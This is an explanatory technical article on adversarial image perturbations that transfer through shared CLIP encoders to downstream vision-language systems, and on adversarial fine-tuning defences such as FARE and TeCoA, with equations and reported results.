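# Defences against adversarial attacks on shared vision-language encoders, and their limits

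## How can one altered image fool many systems that share an encoder?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software can use. Training a good encoder can take hundreds of millions of images, so many developers download one trained by someone else. CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text that OpenAI released in January 2021, is a common choice. Developers have built captioning tools, object detectors and question-answering assistants on top of it. A product built on someone else's encoder is called a downstream system.

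An adversarial attack is a change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong output. Because CLIP's weights are public, an attacker can compute such a change on a private copy of the encoder and then send the altered image to products whose internals are secret. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) did this in *As Firm As Their Foundations* and degraded more than 20 downstream systems without using any system's weights or outputs.

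Some proposed defences train the encoder on attacked images or constrain its representations, and some train a whole vision-language model around a robust encoder. Others leave the weights unchanged and randomise or clean the incoming image, or correct its embedding at run time. Whether any of these protects a system that merely reuses the encoder depends on how its parts connect and what the attacker has access to.

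### CLIP and zero-shot classification

OpenAI trained CLIP's two encoders together on 400 million images with their captions, collected from the internet. In each training step the networks process a batch of $N$ pairs and produce one vector per image and one per caption. The measure of agreement between two vectors is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them: it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, whatever their lengths. Comparing every image in the batch with every caption gives $N^2$ similarities, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

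$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a scale that the training also adjusts. The loss is small only when the image lies much closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. A matching term does the same for each caption.

This training makes zero-shot classification possible, which means sorting images into classes without training a classifier for them. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and the text encoder $T$ embeds each sentence. The image encoder $g$ embeds the picture $x$, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence $t_m$ has the highest cosine similarity to $g(x)$. The prediction therefore depends on the direction of a single image vector, which a small change to the pixels can alter greatly. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026), a survey of the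 field, reports an attack that changes each pixel value by at most one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The attack lowers a small CLIP model's accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on pet breeds, from 83.9% to 0.7% on dishes of food, and from 85.7% to 14.7% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects.

### From the encoder to a language model

A vision-language model, in the sense used here, is a language model that receives image embeddings through a connecting layer and answers in text. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, has about the simplest possible connection. Its encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer that cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces an embedding for each square, or patch. A matrix $W$ then converts these patch embeddings into vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings:

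$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \quad Z_v = g(x)$$

The language model processes the vectors $H_v$ together with the vectors for the user's question, as though they were additional words. Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages, first fitting $W$ alone on 595,000 captioned images, then tuning $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They kept the encoder frozen throughout, meaning that its weights never changed.

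The next version, LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and raised the input from 224 to 336 pixels a side, according to *StableLLaVA* (2023). An image of that size yields 24 × 24 = 576 patches. In *OnceSelect* (2026), which fine-tunes LLaVA on the same frozen encoder, each patch embedding comes from CLIP's second-to-last layer and has 1,024 numbers, which the connector maps to 4,096. The language model therefore uses hundreds of patch vectors, while zero-shot classification uses one vector for the whole image. An attack or defence aimed at that one vector may not have the same effect on the patch vectors.

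*OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) describes five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that use the same encoder, a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14, but connect it to the language model differently. A small trainable network, the Perceiver resampler, condenses the patch embeddings. New cross-attention layers, inserted between the layers of a frozen language model, then let each word of the text draw on the image. The largest model has one such layer for every four layers of the language model.

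Both designs have the form $h(g(x), q)$, where $g$ is an encoder whose weights anyone can download, $x$ is the image, and $h$ is the rest of the system, which also takes the question $q$. Since $h$ gets information about the image only from $g$, an attacker can mislead it by finding an altered image $x'$ whose embeddings resemble those of an unrelated picture. Then $h$ will answer about the unrelated picture, whatever the question and however good the language model. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo date from 2023, but the pattern has persisted, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents LLaVA as the minimal template for adding vision to a language model.

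### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change the image, because fooling a model by repainting the whole picture would prove nothing about the model. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. With ε = 4/255, each red, green or blue value may rise or fall by at most four steps on the 0–255 scale. All the values may change by the full amount at once, so a change that is invisible at any one point can still move the embedding far.

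Within the budget, the standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues described in 2017. A neural network is differentiable, so the attacker can compute how a tiny change in each pixel would alter some quantity of interest, for instance the similarity between the attacked embedding and the original one. PGD moves every pixel a fixed distance in the helpful direction, pulls back whatever has left the budget, and repeats. If $\delta_t$ is the perturbation after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ the similarity that the attacker means to lower, then

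$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(\delta_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big)$$

Suppose three pixels have values of 100, 253 and 40, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. Earlier steps have left a perturbation of +7, +1 and −3, and the gradient of the similarity at these pixels is −0.02, −0.40 and +0.001. The attacker uses only the signs of the gradient and steps against them, adding +2, +2 and −2, which makes the perturbation +9, +3 and −5. The first value exceeds the budget, so it is reduced to +8. The pixels would now be 108, 256 and 35, but the maximum pixel value is 255, so the second is set to 255. The attacker then computes a new gradient on the new image. An attack on an embedding usually starts from random noise within the budget, because the similarity is at its maximum on the unaltered image and the gradient there is zero.

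The number and size of the steps affect how well the attack works, and a weak attack makes the model under test look more robust than it is. A later variant, APGD, therefore sets its step size automatically.

### What the attacker holds

The weakest attacker considered here has only the public encoder and knows nothing about the connecting layer, the language model or the question a user will ask. Such an attacker can mount only an encoder-level attack, altering the image to shift its embedding and relying on that shift to make the rest of the system fail.

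An attacker with the complete downstream system can also run a task-level attack, which follows the gradient of the system's own loss on the correct answer. LLaVA's weights are public too, so an attacker can compute this gradient from the output text back through the language model and the connector to the pixels. The attack needs a question and a correct answer, and it tunes the image to both.

The most dangerous attacker also knows which defence is in use and designs an adaptive attack, meaning one tailored to that defence. If the defence adds random noise to the image, the attacker averages the gradient over many samples of the noise. If it edits the embedding, the attacker differentiates through the edit as well.

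The usual labels blur these distinctions, so it is safer to check what the attacker had access to. *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack that uses only the encoder "gray-box" because the attacker has part of the target. Hu and colleagues describe their targets as black boxes that the attacker can neither inspect nor query, but explicitly allow the attacker's own model to share components with the target.

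A robust score, the score on attacked images, applies only to the attacker it was measured against. In Fu's survey comparing defences for zero-shot classification, the methods that clean the image or correct the embedding mostly score higher than the retrained encoders under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 1/255. Fu does not say whether the attack took the cleaning or correction into account. If it did not, the retrained encoders faced an attacker who knew their weights, while the other methods faced one who was unaware of the defence. The ranking could change if both faced the same attacker.

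### The Patch Representation Misalignment attack

Hu and colleagues set out in March 2024 to find how much damage the weakest of these attackers can do. Their method, Patch Representation Misalignment, takes a public CLIP encoder and lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked embedding of every patch, in every layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{p}\frac{f_l^p\cdot f_l'^{\,p}}{\|f_l^p\|\,\|f_l'^{\,p}\|}$$

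Here $f_l^p$ is the vector for patch $p$ in layer $l$ on the clean image, and $f_l'^{\,p}$ is its counterpart on the attacked image. The sum also includes the class token, an extra vector in which the transformer gathers information about the whole image. The formula does not use a label, a question or a task.

Hu and colleagues ran the attack for 250 steps with a budget of 8/255, randomly resizing the image at each step so that the perturbation would survive in systems that work at other resolutions. Their pseudocode uses the signed step shown above, but they describe using AdamW, a more elaborate optimiser, in the experiments. They ran everything twice, once on a CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder and once on ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with a quite different internal structure. The targets were eleven segmentation systems (which assign a class to every pixel), six object detectors, three captioning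 systems and two question-answering systems, several of them in more than one size. The table gives some of the scores. Higher is better, and only scores on the same line are comparable.

| Task and measure | System (its encoder) | Clean | Attacked via ViT-B/16 | Attacked via ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | SAN (ViT-B) | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | SAN (ViT-L) | 57.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
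| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | FC-CLIP (ConvNeXt-L) | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| Detection, average precision, classes seen in training | Detic (ViT-B/16) | 51.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| Detection, average precision, new classes | Detic (ViT-B/16) | 27.8 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Captioning, CIDEr | OpenFlamingo (ViT-L/14) | 87.3 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Captioning, CIDEr | LLaVA (ViT-L/14) | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
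| Question answering, accuracy in % | OpenFlamingo (ViT-L/14) | 31.9 | 20.8 | 26.6 |
| Question answering, accuracy in % | LLaVA (ViT-L/14) | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

CIDEr scores a caption by its overlap with captions that people wrote, and it can exceed 100.

The attacks hurt segmentation most, and it failed almost completely when the attacker's encoder matched the target's. Under the strongest attack, detectors kept on average 29% of their clean score for classes seen in training and 14% for new ones. Hu and colleagues expected that gap, because detectors have to rely on CLIP's knowledge for new classes. Captioning lost roughly half its score under the ViT-B/16 attack. Question answering was affected least and kept about two thirds of its score.

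That last figure is hard to interpret because none of the captioning or question-answering systems in the study uses either of the attacker's encoders. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the larger ViT-L/14, so their results come from attacks made with a different encoder from the same family. Hu and colleagues suggest that the effect may also be mild because question-answering models learn to guess from the wording of the question and so depend less on the picture. The study cannot separate the two explanations, but SAN's result gives the second some support, since SAN lost three quarters of its score even when its encoder was a ViT-L and the attacker's was a ViT-B.

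The systems often made the same mistake on the same image. In one example, most of them reported a person in a scene that had none, whether they were outlining objects, detecting them or describing the scene. The perturbation had moved the embedding towards something the downstream systems recognised in common, rather than just corrupting it.

### Why disturbing every patch carries across tasks

An attacker who does not know the target's task cannot tell which part of the encoder's output it will use. A zero-shot classifier uses the vector for the whole image. A segmentation system needs the patch vectors because it must label every region, and LLaVA passes patch vectors to its language model. Some systems, such as SAN, take features from selected intermediate layers, so changes confined to other layers may not affect their output. Disturbing every patch in every layer covers all these cases.

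Hu and colleagues tested this reasoning with reduced versions of the attack. The full attack lowered the segmentation system CAT-Seg's score on COCO-Stuff images from 46.2 to 4.2. Attacking only the class token, again in all layers, lowered it to 22.2, and attacking every token of one middle layer lowered it to 10.2. Treating the patches separately also mattered, since the score fell only to 12.1 when the attack joined all of a layer's vectors into one long vector. The paper's figures for attacking only the last layer are almost identical to those for an attack without random resizing, so one of the two rows is probably a mistake.

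The choice of cosine similarity reflects CLIP's training, which compares the directions of feature vectors and ignores their lengths. An attack that instead maximised the straight-line distance between clean and attacked features left CAT-Seg with a score of 27.3. The training of the attacker's encoder made a difference of similar size. CAT-Seg kept 24.4 when Hu and colleagues computed the perturbation on a network with the same architecture that had been trained for ordinary image classification. A shared architecture therefore explains only part of the transfer, and much of it seems to come from features learned through CLIP-style training. This also helps explain why an attack computed on one CLIP encoder harms systems that use another, a problem that VEAttack and other later work study further.

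A task-level attack uses much more information than an encoder-level attack, but it has hardly any advantage on the system it was computed against. With full access to SAN, an attack that followed SAN's own training loss lowered its score to 7.1, while the encoder-level attack lowered it to 6.1. On DeOP, another segmentation system, the task-level attack did slightly better, lowering the score to 4.6, compared with 5.7 for the encoder-level attack. The task-level attack is far weaker on a system it was not computed against. Images computed against SAN lowered DeOP's score only from 48.7 to 37.2. All these systems were undefended, and the two attacks may not perform so similarly once an encoder has been hardened against only one of them.

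### When the attacker has the exact encoder

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues filled the gap left by Hu and colleagues by attacking eight vision-language models, each through its own encoder: OpenAI's CLIP for LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and two others, the related EVA CLIP for three more, and a further-trained vision transformer for the last. Their VT-Attack kept the budget at 8/255 but ran PGD for 1,000 steps, using the sum of three objectives. It moves each patch embedding away from its clean value, moves it away from the centre of its original cluster of similar patches, and moves the whole-image vector away from the caption's text embedding. The third objective requires a caption, which an attacker may have to write, but the attack on LLaVA is nearly as strong without it.

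Wang and colleagues used CLIP similarity to measure how well the models' captions still matched the original pictures. The attack lowered LLaVA's score from 31.9 to 20.3 and OpenFlamingo's from 32.0 to 17.5. These scores have no natural zero, so the outputs are easier to judge. Shown an attacked photograph of a dog lying on the ground, LLaVA described "a person holding a cellphone".

They also tested one model, Otter, on several types of task, with ten prompts for each, and had people judge the answers. An earlier end-to-end attack, which follows the gradient of the complete model, spoiled 81.2% of short captions but only 13.7% of answers to simple questions, such as whether there is a pen in the image. Faint random noise spoiled 11.4% of those same answers, so the end-to-end attack had almost no effect beyond captioning. VT-Attack spoiled 91.4% of the captions and 71.5% of the answers. The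 likely reason is that a gradient taken through the whole model fits the image to one prompt, while an attack on the embedding removes information that every prompt needs. The 71.5% figure also suggests that question answering held up in the earlier study in large part because the encoders did not match, though the two studies used different questions and measures.

In both studies, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each picture. Later attacks, such as X-Transfer, use a single universal perturbation designed to work on many pictures.

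### What a defence has to achieve

A hardened encoder $g'$ that replaces $g$ must preserve clean performance, the score on unaltered images. This requirement is strict for systems already in use. LLaVA's connector, for example, was trained to translate the embeddings that $g$ produces, so if $g'(x)$ drifts far from $g(x)$ on ordinary photographs, the language model receives vectors it was not trained to interpret. The new encoder must also improve robust performance by keeping $g'(x')$ close to $g'(x)$ for every $x'$ within the budget. An encoder that gave the same output for every image would meet this second condition perfectly but be useless, so a robust score means little without the clean score.

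Both conditions have to hold in systems the defender has never seen. When hardening a public encoder, the defender cannot know which layers later developers will use, what connector they will add, or what users will ask. Yet the most common test, which also takes the least compute, is zero-shot classification. It examines only one vector per image, while LLaVA-1.5 passes 576 different vectors to its language model.

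## How is an encoder made resistant by adversarial training?

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images until it gives the right output despite the attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained image classifiers this way in 2014, and Madry and colleagues gave the method its present form, with PGD as the attack, in 2017. Training CLIP this way from the start would mean attacking all 400 million of its images at every pass, so most researchers use adversarial fine-tuning, which starts from OpenAI's finished weights and continues the training for a short time on attacked images. The methods below keep the text encoder fixed and train only the image encoder. As before, $g$ is the original image encoder and $g'$ is the copy under training.

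### The inner attack and the outer update

A training step begins with a batch of ordinary images. The weights of $g'$ stay fixed while PGD looks for a perturbation of each image, within the budget, that makes the training loss as large as possible. Then the roles change. The attacked images stay fixed, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make the loss on them smaller. The next batch meets a slightly different encoder, so the search for damaging images starts afresh. Written as one formula, the procedure is

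$$\min_{g'} \sum_i \; \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(g', x_i')$$

where $\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the update.

PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. It finds a damaging image, but not necessarily the most damaging one, so the encoder may learn to resist weak attacks and still fail against a longer search. The inner search also accounts for most of the computation. Ten PGD steps need ten forward and backward passes, and the update needs one more, so each batch takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

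All the methods in this section use this loop or a close variant. They differ mainly in the loss $L$, which defines what counts as damage.

### TeCoA and its class names

Mao and colleagues introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA, in 2023. It treats CLIP as a zero-shot classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and trains it to name the right class under attack. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write its loss as

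$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(g'(x'), T(t_y))\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(g'(x'), T(t_m))\big)}$$

Here $t_y$ is the sentence for the correct class and the sum runs over the sentences for all $K$ classes. The attack pushes the image's embedding away from the correct sentence and towards the others, and the update pulls it back.

Schlarmann and colleagues find two faults in this loss. One is that it involves only the names of ImageNet's classes. It doesn't constrain the similarity between an image and any other text, so training can badly distort the embedding for classes outside the list. In their tests, TeCoA training at ε = 2/255 raised the encoder's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 74.9% to 80.2%, but lowered it from 77.9% to 50.1% on car models and from 31.8% to 14.0% on aircraft models.

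The other fault is that cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. Suppose the original embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the vector for the correct sentence is (1, 0). Their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. If fine-tuning doubles the embedding to (6, 8), the cosine is 6/10, which is still 0.6, so the TeCoA loss does not change. But a connecting layer uses the embedding's actual values. A row (2, 1) of its matrix turns the original embedding into 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 and the doubled one into 20, so the language model receives an input twice as large as the one it was trained on. A developer could fix this by retraining the connecting layer, but then the encoder would no longer be a plug-in replacement.

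### FARE and the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings (FARE), uses no class names. A frozen copy of the original encoder processes the clean image, and the output serves as the target for the attacked one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(g', x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|g'(x') - g(x)\|_2^2$$

The attack moves the new encoder's output as far as possible from the original encoder's output on the clean image, and the training update moves it back. In the doubling example, the loss would be at least 25, the squared distance between (6, 8) and (3, 4), so FARE does penalise a change of length.

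The loss also covers clean images, because the maximum is taken over a set of candidates that includes the unaltered image. If the true maximum is 4, then $g'(x)$ and the new encoder's embeddings of all attacked versions of $x$ lie within a distance of 2 of $g(x)$. One term can therefore serve both conditions for a plug-in encoder, which are closeness to the old embedding on ordinary photographs and stability under attack.

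Schlarmann and colleagues train on the ImageNet images, without their labels, for two passes, with ten PGD steps per image and a step size of 1/255. They train one version at a budget of 2/255 and another at 4/255, called FARE² and FARE⁴, and train TeCoA² and TeCoA⁴ with the same settings for comparison. They estimate that this takes about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. A rough count gives a similar figure. CLIP's training went through 400 million images 32 times, or 12.8 billion in all, while two passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million images, at eleven times the usual compute per image, are equivalent to about 28 million.

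Schlarmann and colleagues compute FARE's loss only on the class token, the vector for the whole image, but LLaVA uses patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. FARE therefore doesn't directly limit how much the vectors that LLaVA uses can change. If they stay close to the original ones, this is probably because the same weights produce the class token and the patch vectors, and brief fine-tuning changes those weights only a little. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried including all the tokens in the loss, but in early experiments this took more memory and brought no improvement.

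### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

FARE controls distances, while zero-shot classification compares directions. Theorem 3.1 in *Robust CLIP* connects the two. For any sentence $t$,

$$\big|\cos(g'(x), T(t)) - \cos(g(x), T(t))\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|g(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|g'(x)\|_2}\right)\|g'(x)-g(x)\|_2$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 1, its cosine with any sentence can change by at most (2/10) × 1 = 0.2. An image whose cosine with a sentence was 0.5 will therefore stay between 0.3 and 0.7.

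The proof scales both embeddings to length 1, which leaves every cosine unchanged. The cosine with a sentence can change by at most the distance between the two scaled vectors. That distance comes partly from the displacement and partly from the difference in length between the original embeddings, which never exceeds the displacement. The distance is therefore at most twice the displacement divided by the length. The same reasoning holds for any two vectors, so $g'(x')$ can replace $g'(x)$ and the bound also applies to attacked images.

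The bound is loose, because a displacement of 1 can turn a vector of length 10 by at most 5.7 degrees, which changes a cosine by only about 0.1. A guarantee that no cosine changes by more than 0.2 ensures that the classification stays the same only if the winning class leads by more than 0.4, since its cosine may fall by 0.2 while a rival's rises by 0.2.

Schlarmann and colleagues also measured how far the embeddings move, using 500 ImageNet photographs. On clean images, the average squared distance from the original embedding was 32.7 for FARE² and 47.6 for FARE⁴, compared with 236.9 for TeCoA² and 292.7 for TeCoA⁴. Under an attack at 4/255, it was 81.9 for FARE⁴, 335.0 for TeCoA⁴ and 903.8 for the undefended encoder. On average, then, TeCoA⁴ moves the embedding of a clean photograph further than the attack moves FARE⁴'s. But even a squared distance of 32.7 corresponds to a displacement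 of about 5.7, at which the theorem guarantees a change below 0.2 only if the embedding has a length of at least 57. The theorem gives a reason to expect that FARE preserves classification, but tests are needed to establish how well it does so.

### Zero-shot accuracy and its price

Schlarmann and colleagues ran those tests in 2024 on ImageNet and 13 other collections, which range from pets and flowers to satellite photographs and tissue slides. They attacked 1,000 images from each collection. The attacker knew the encoder's weights and the class sentences, and ran two kinds of APGD for 100 steps each against the classifier's own decision, which makes this a task-level attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

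| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 others, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE² | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

Both methods turn an encoder with no resistance into one that classifies a good share of attacked images correctly, but both reduce accuracy on clean images. Outside ImageNet, clean accuracy falls by 6 points for FARE² and 12 for FARE⁴, and by 13 and 19 for the corresponding TeCoA encoders.

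FARE's advantage is mostly this smaller clean loss. Under attack the two methods perform similarly, except at 4/255, twice the training budget, where FARE² does clearly worse than TeCoA². The same pattern appears in a smaller test, in which Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods at 1/255 on CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder. Both reached about 38% on the other collections when attacked at 1/255, but at 4/255 TeCoA kept 9.6% and FARE 2.9%. Staying near the original embedding seems to make the encoder less resistant to attacks that exceed the training budget.

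The averages include the tissue slides from PCAM, which has only two classes, so guessing scores about 50%. FARE⁴ scores 50.0% on clean slides and 50.2% on attacked ones, which suggests that it gives nearly the same answer whatever the slide shows. If so, its robust score there is not evidence of robustness. Without PCAM, FARE⁴'s small lead over TeCoA⁴ at 4/255 almost disappears (an average of 31.0% against 30.9%), but its lead at 2/255 remains.

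Losses in clean accuracy vary just as much between collections. FARE⁴ scores 87.1% on pets, compared with 93.2% for the original encoder, but on EuroSAT's satellite photographs accuracy drops from 62.6% to 18.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. This may be because FARE's training objective keeps embeddings close to the original encoder's only on the ImageNet photographs used in training, few of which look like satellite images. A developer working with an unusual kind of image therefore cannot rely on the average clean accuracy.

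### Sim-CLIP and the missing anchor

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, changed both the measure of distance and the target. Their method passes the clean and the attacked image through the same encoder under training and raises the cosine similarity between the two outputs. With $R = g'(x)$ and $R' = g'(x')$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(R', \text{sg}(R)\big) + \cos\big(R, \text{sg}(R')\big)\Big]$$

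Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant when computing the update. The first term moves only the attacked embedding towards the clean one, and the second moves only the clean embedding towards the attacked one.

The stop-gradient is there to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same output, making both cosines 1 and the loss as low as possible. Holding one side constant discourages this. FARE avoids the problem because its frozen target differs from image to image.

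Hossain and Imteaj argue against FARE's squared distance because, they say, distances between points become nearly uniform in high-dimensional spaces, which makes similar and dissimilar images hard to tell apart, and because squared distance favours small pixel-level variations over meaning. Neither objection is convincing as it stands. FARE measures distances between embeddings, not pixels. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 times their cosine similarity, so the two measures carry the same information once length is set aside.

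Sim-CLIP differs mainly in that its loss ignores the length of embeddings and does not use the frozen original encoder. Doubling an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8) does not increase the loss, just as in TeCoA, and the embeddings of clean images can change direction as long as those of attacked images change with them. The new encoder stays near the old one mainly because training is short, with two passes over ImageNet at a low learning rate. This is evidently enough for Hossain and Imteaj to use the encoder in an unchanged LLaVA, but the loss does not guarantee that the encoders stay close.

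Hossain and Imteaj report that their encoder trained at 4/255 beats TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ by an average of 3.4 points in zero-shot classification under attacks at 2/255. They give accuracy only under attack, so any loss of accuracy on clean images is unknown. They list PCAM and EuroSAT among the datasets with substantial gains, but the earlier encoders did hardly better than guessing on both. It is also unclear whether the training attack uses labels, because they describe the method as label-free but their formula for PGD uses a cross-entropy loss on the image's true label.

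### AdPO and the answers of a small language model

FARE and Sim-CLIP compare embeddings without testing how a language model would respond to them. In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) include a language model in the training. They attach CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder to a language model of only 450 million parameters and use the combined system's answers to evaluate the encoder. The training updates only the encoder, which they can then move into larger systems.

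For each image, the method computes an attacked version with an encoder-level attack that pushes the embedding away from the original's clean embedding, much as in FARE. The small system then answers a question such as "What is the content of the image?" for both versions. Its description of the clean image becomes the preferred answer $y_w$, and its description of the attacked image becomes the rejected answer $y_l$, so no one has to label or caption the images.

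Preference optimisation, a technique that developers normally use to fit language models to human judgements, then acts on these pairs. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the system gives to an answer and $\pi_0$ the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The loss is

$$L_P = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, q)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x, q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x', q)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x', q)}\right)$$

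where $q$ is the question, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If an update makes the good description of the clean image twice as probable and the bad description of the attacked image half as probable, the bracket becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) ≈ 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

This loss protects clean performance but adds little robustness by itself, because making one wrong description less probable does not make the right one more probable. Liu, Gui and colleagues also cite earlier findings that preference training can learn which wording to favour while neglecting the image. They therefore add a term, $L_A = -\log \pi(y_w \mid x', q)$, which rewards the system for giving the clean description when it receives the attacked image. The full loss is $L_P + \lambda L_A$ with $\lambda = 1$. They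 contradict themselves about the effect of increasing $\lambda$, which improves robustness according to their description of the method but clean performance according to their experiments section. The formula supports the first account, since $L_A$ is the term that trains for correct answers on attacked images.

AdPO's loss constrains the embedding only indirectly, by requiring the small system to keep describing clean images well through a connector that training does not change. The encoder may therefore change whatever that system does not use, which gives it more freedom than FARE does. This freedom is a risk if a larger system relies on something the small one does not use. Liu, Gui and colleagues mainly test captioning and question answering, where they report better clean and attacked scores than FARE's on most measures.

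### Captions in place of class names

A caption carries more information than a class name, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, use captions to bring text back into the loss. Their method, DAFT, adds two terms, $L_{\text{sem}} + \gamma L_{\text{vis}}$, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The visual term $L_{\text{vis}}$ is FARE's squared distance between the attacked embedding and the original encoder's clean one. The semantic term compares the attacked image with captions:

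$$L_{\text{sem}} = \max\big(\cos(g'(x'), T(c^-)) - \cos(g'(x'), T(c^+)) + a,\; 0\big)$$

Here $c^+$ is the image's own caption, $c^-$ is the other caption in the batch currently closest to the attacked image, and $a = 0.2$ is a margin. If the attacked image has a cosine of 0.25 with its own caption and 0.20 with the nearest wrong one, the loss is 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.15. The loss reaches zero only when the cosine with the right caption is 0.2 higher than with the wrong one. The inner attack raises the sum of both terms, so the encoder trains on images that disturb both the embedding and its match with the text.

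Wang, Zhang and colleagues provided a later check on TeCoA and FARE by training them on the same data as DAFT and another older method, PMG-AFT. PMG-AFT is a version of TeCoA that also keeps the new encoder's outputs near those of the original. The training images came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions and labels for 80 kinds of object. All the training used a budget of 4/255. The results are percentages averaged over 11 collections.

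| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 40.4 | 26.9 | 16.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 40.1 | 26.5 | 16.8 |
| FARE | 58.3 | 37.7 | 21.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

TeCoA does far worse here than in the 2024 tests, where it roughly matched FARE under attack. The likely cause is that COCO has only 80 class names, while ImageNet has 1,000. Both studies test encoders trained at 4/255 on the same collection of car models, so the results can be compared directly. TeCoA's clean accuracy on this collection is 37.9% after training on ImageNet and 20.3% after training on COCO, while FARE's is 63.8% and 61.9%. This study by other researchers therefore supports the complaint that TeCoA depends on its class names, and it shows that FARE is much less sensitive to its training images.

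DAFT's accuracy under attack is modestly higher than FARE's, by 1.2 points at 2/255 and 1.4 at 4/255, but its clean accuracy is 0.9 points lower. Nearly half of the gain at 2/255 comes from EuroSAT, where DAFT scores 9.9% and FARE 3.7%, both below the 10% expected from guessing. Without EuroSAT, DAFT's lead falls to 0.7 points at 2/255 but rises to 1.8 at 4/255.

DAFT's ablations are more informative than its lead. At 2/255, the visual term alone, which amounts to FARE, gives 37.7%, and captions alone give 33.7%. Adding captions to the visual term raises the score to 38.9%, but adding class labels instead lowers it to 26.5%. Text supervision is therefore not harmful in itself, though a narrow set of texts can undo some of the visual term's benefit.

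When Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose the least similar wrong caption instead of the most similar one, robust accuracy fell to 0.2%. They argue that such an easy comparison soon brings the semantic loss to zero and stops the learning. The drop is still hard to explain, because training with the visual term alone reaches 37.7%. Accuracy should have stayed at about that level unless this test left the visual term out.

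*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also enriches the text, using fuller descriptions to compute the training attacks so that they still work when the wording changes slightly. It claims a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

### How close the new embedding should stay

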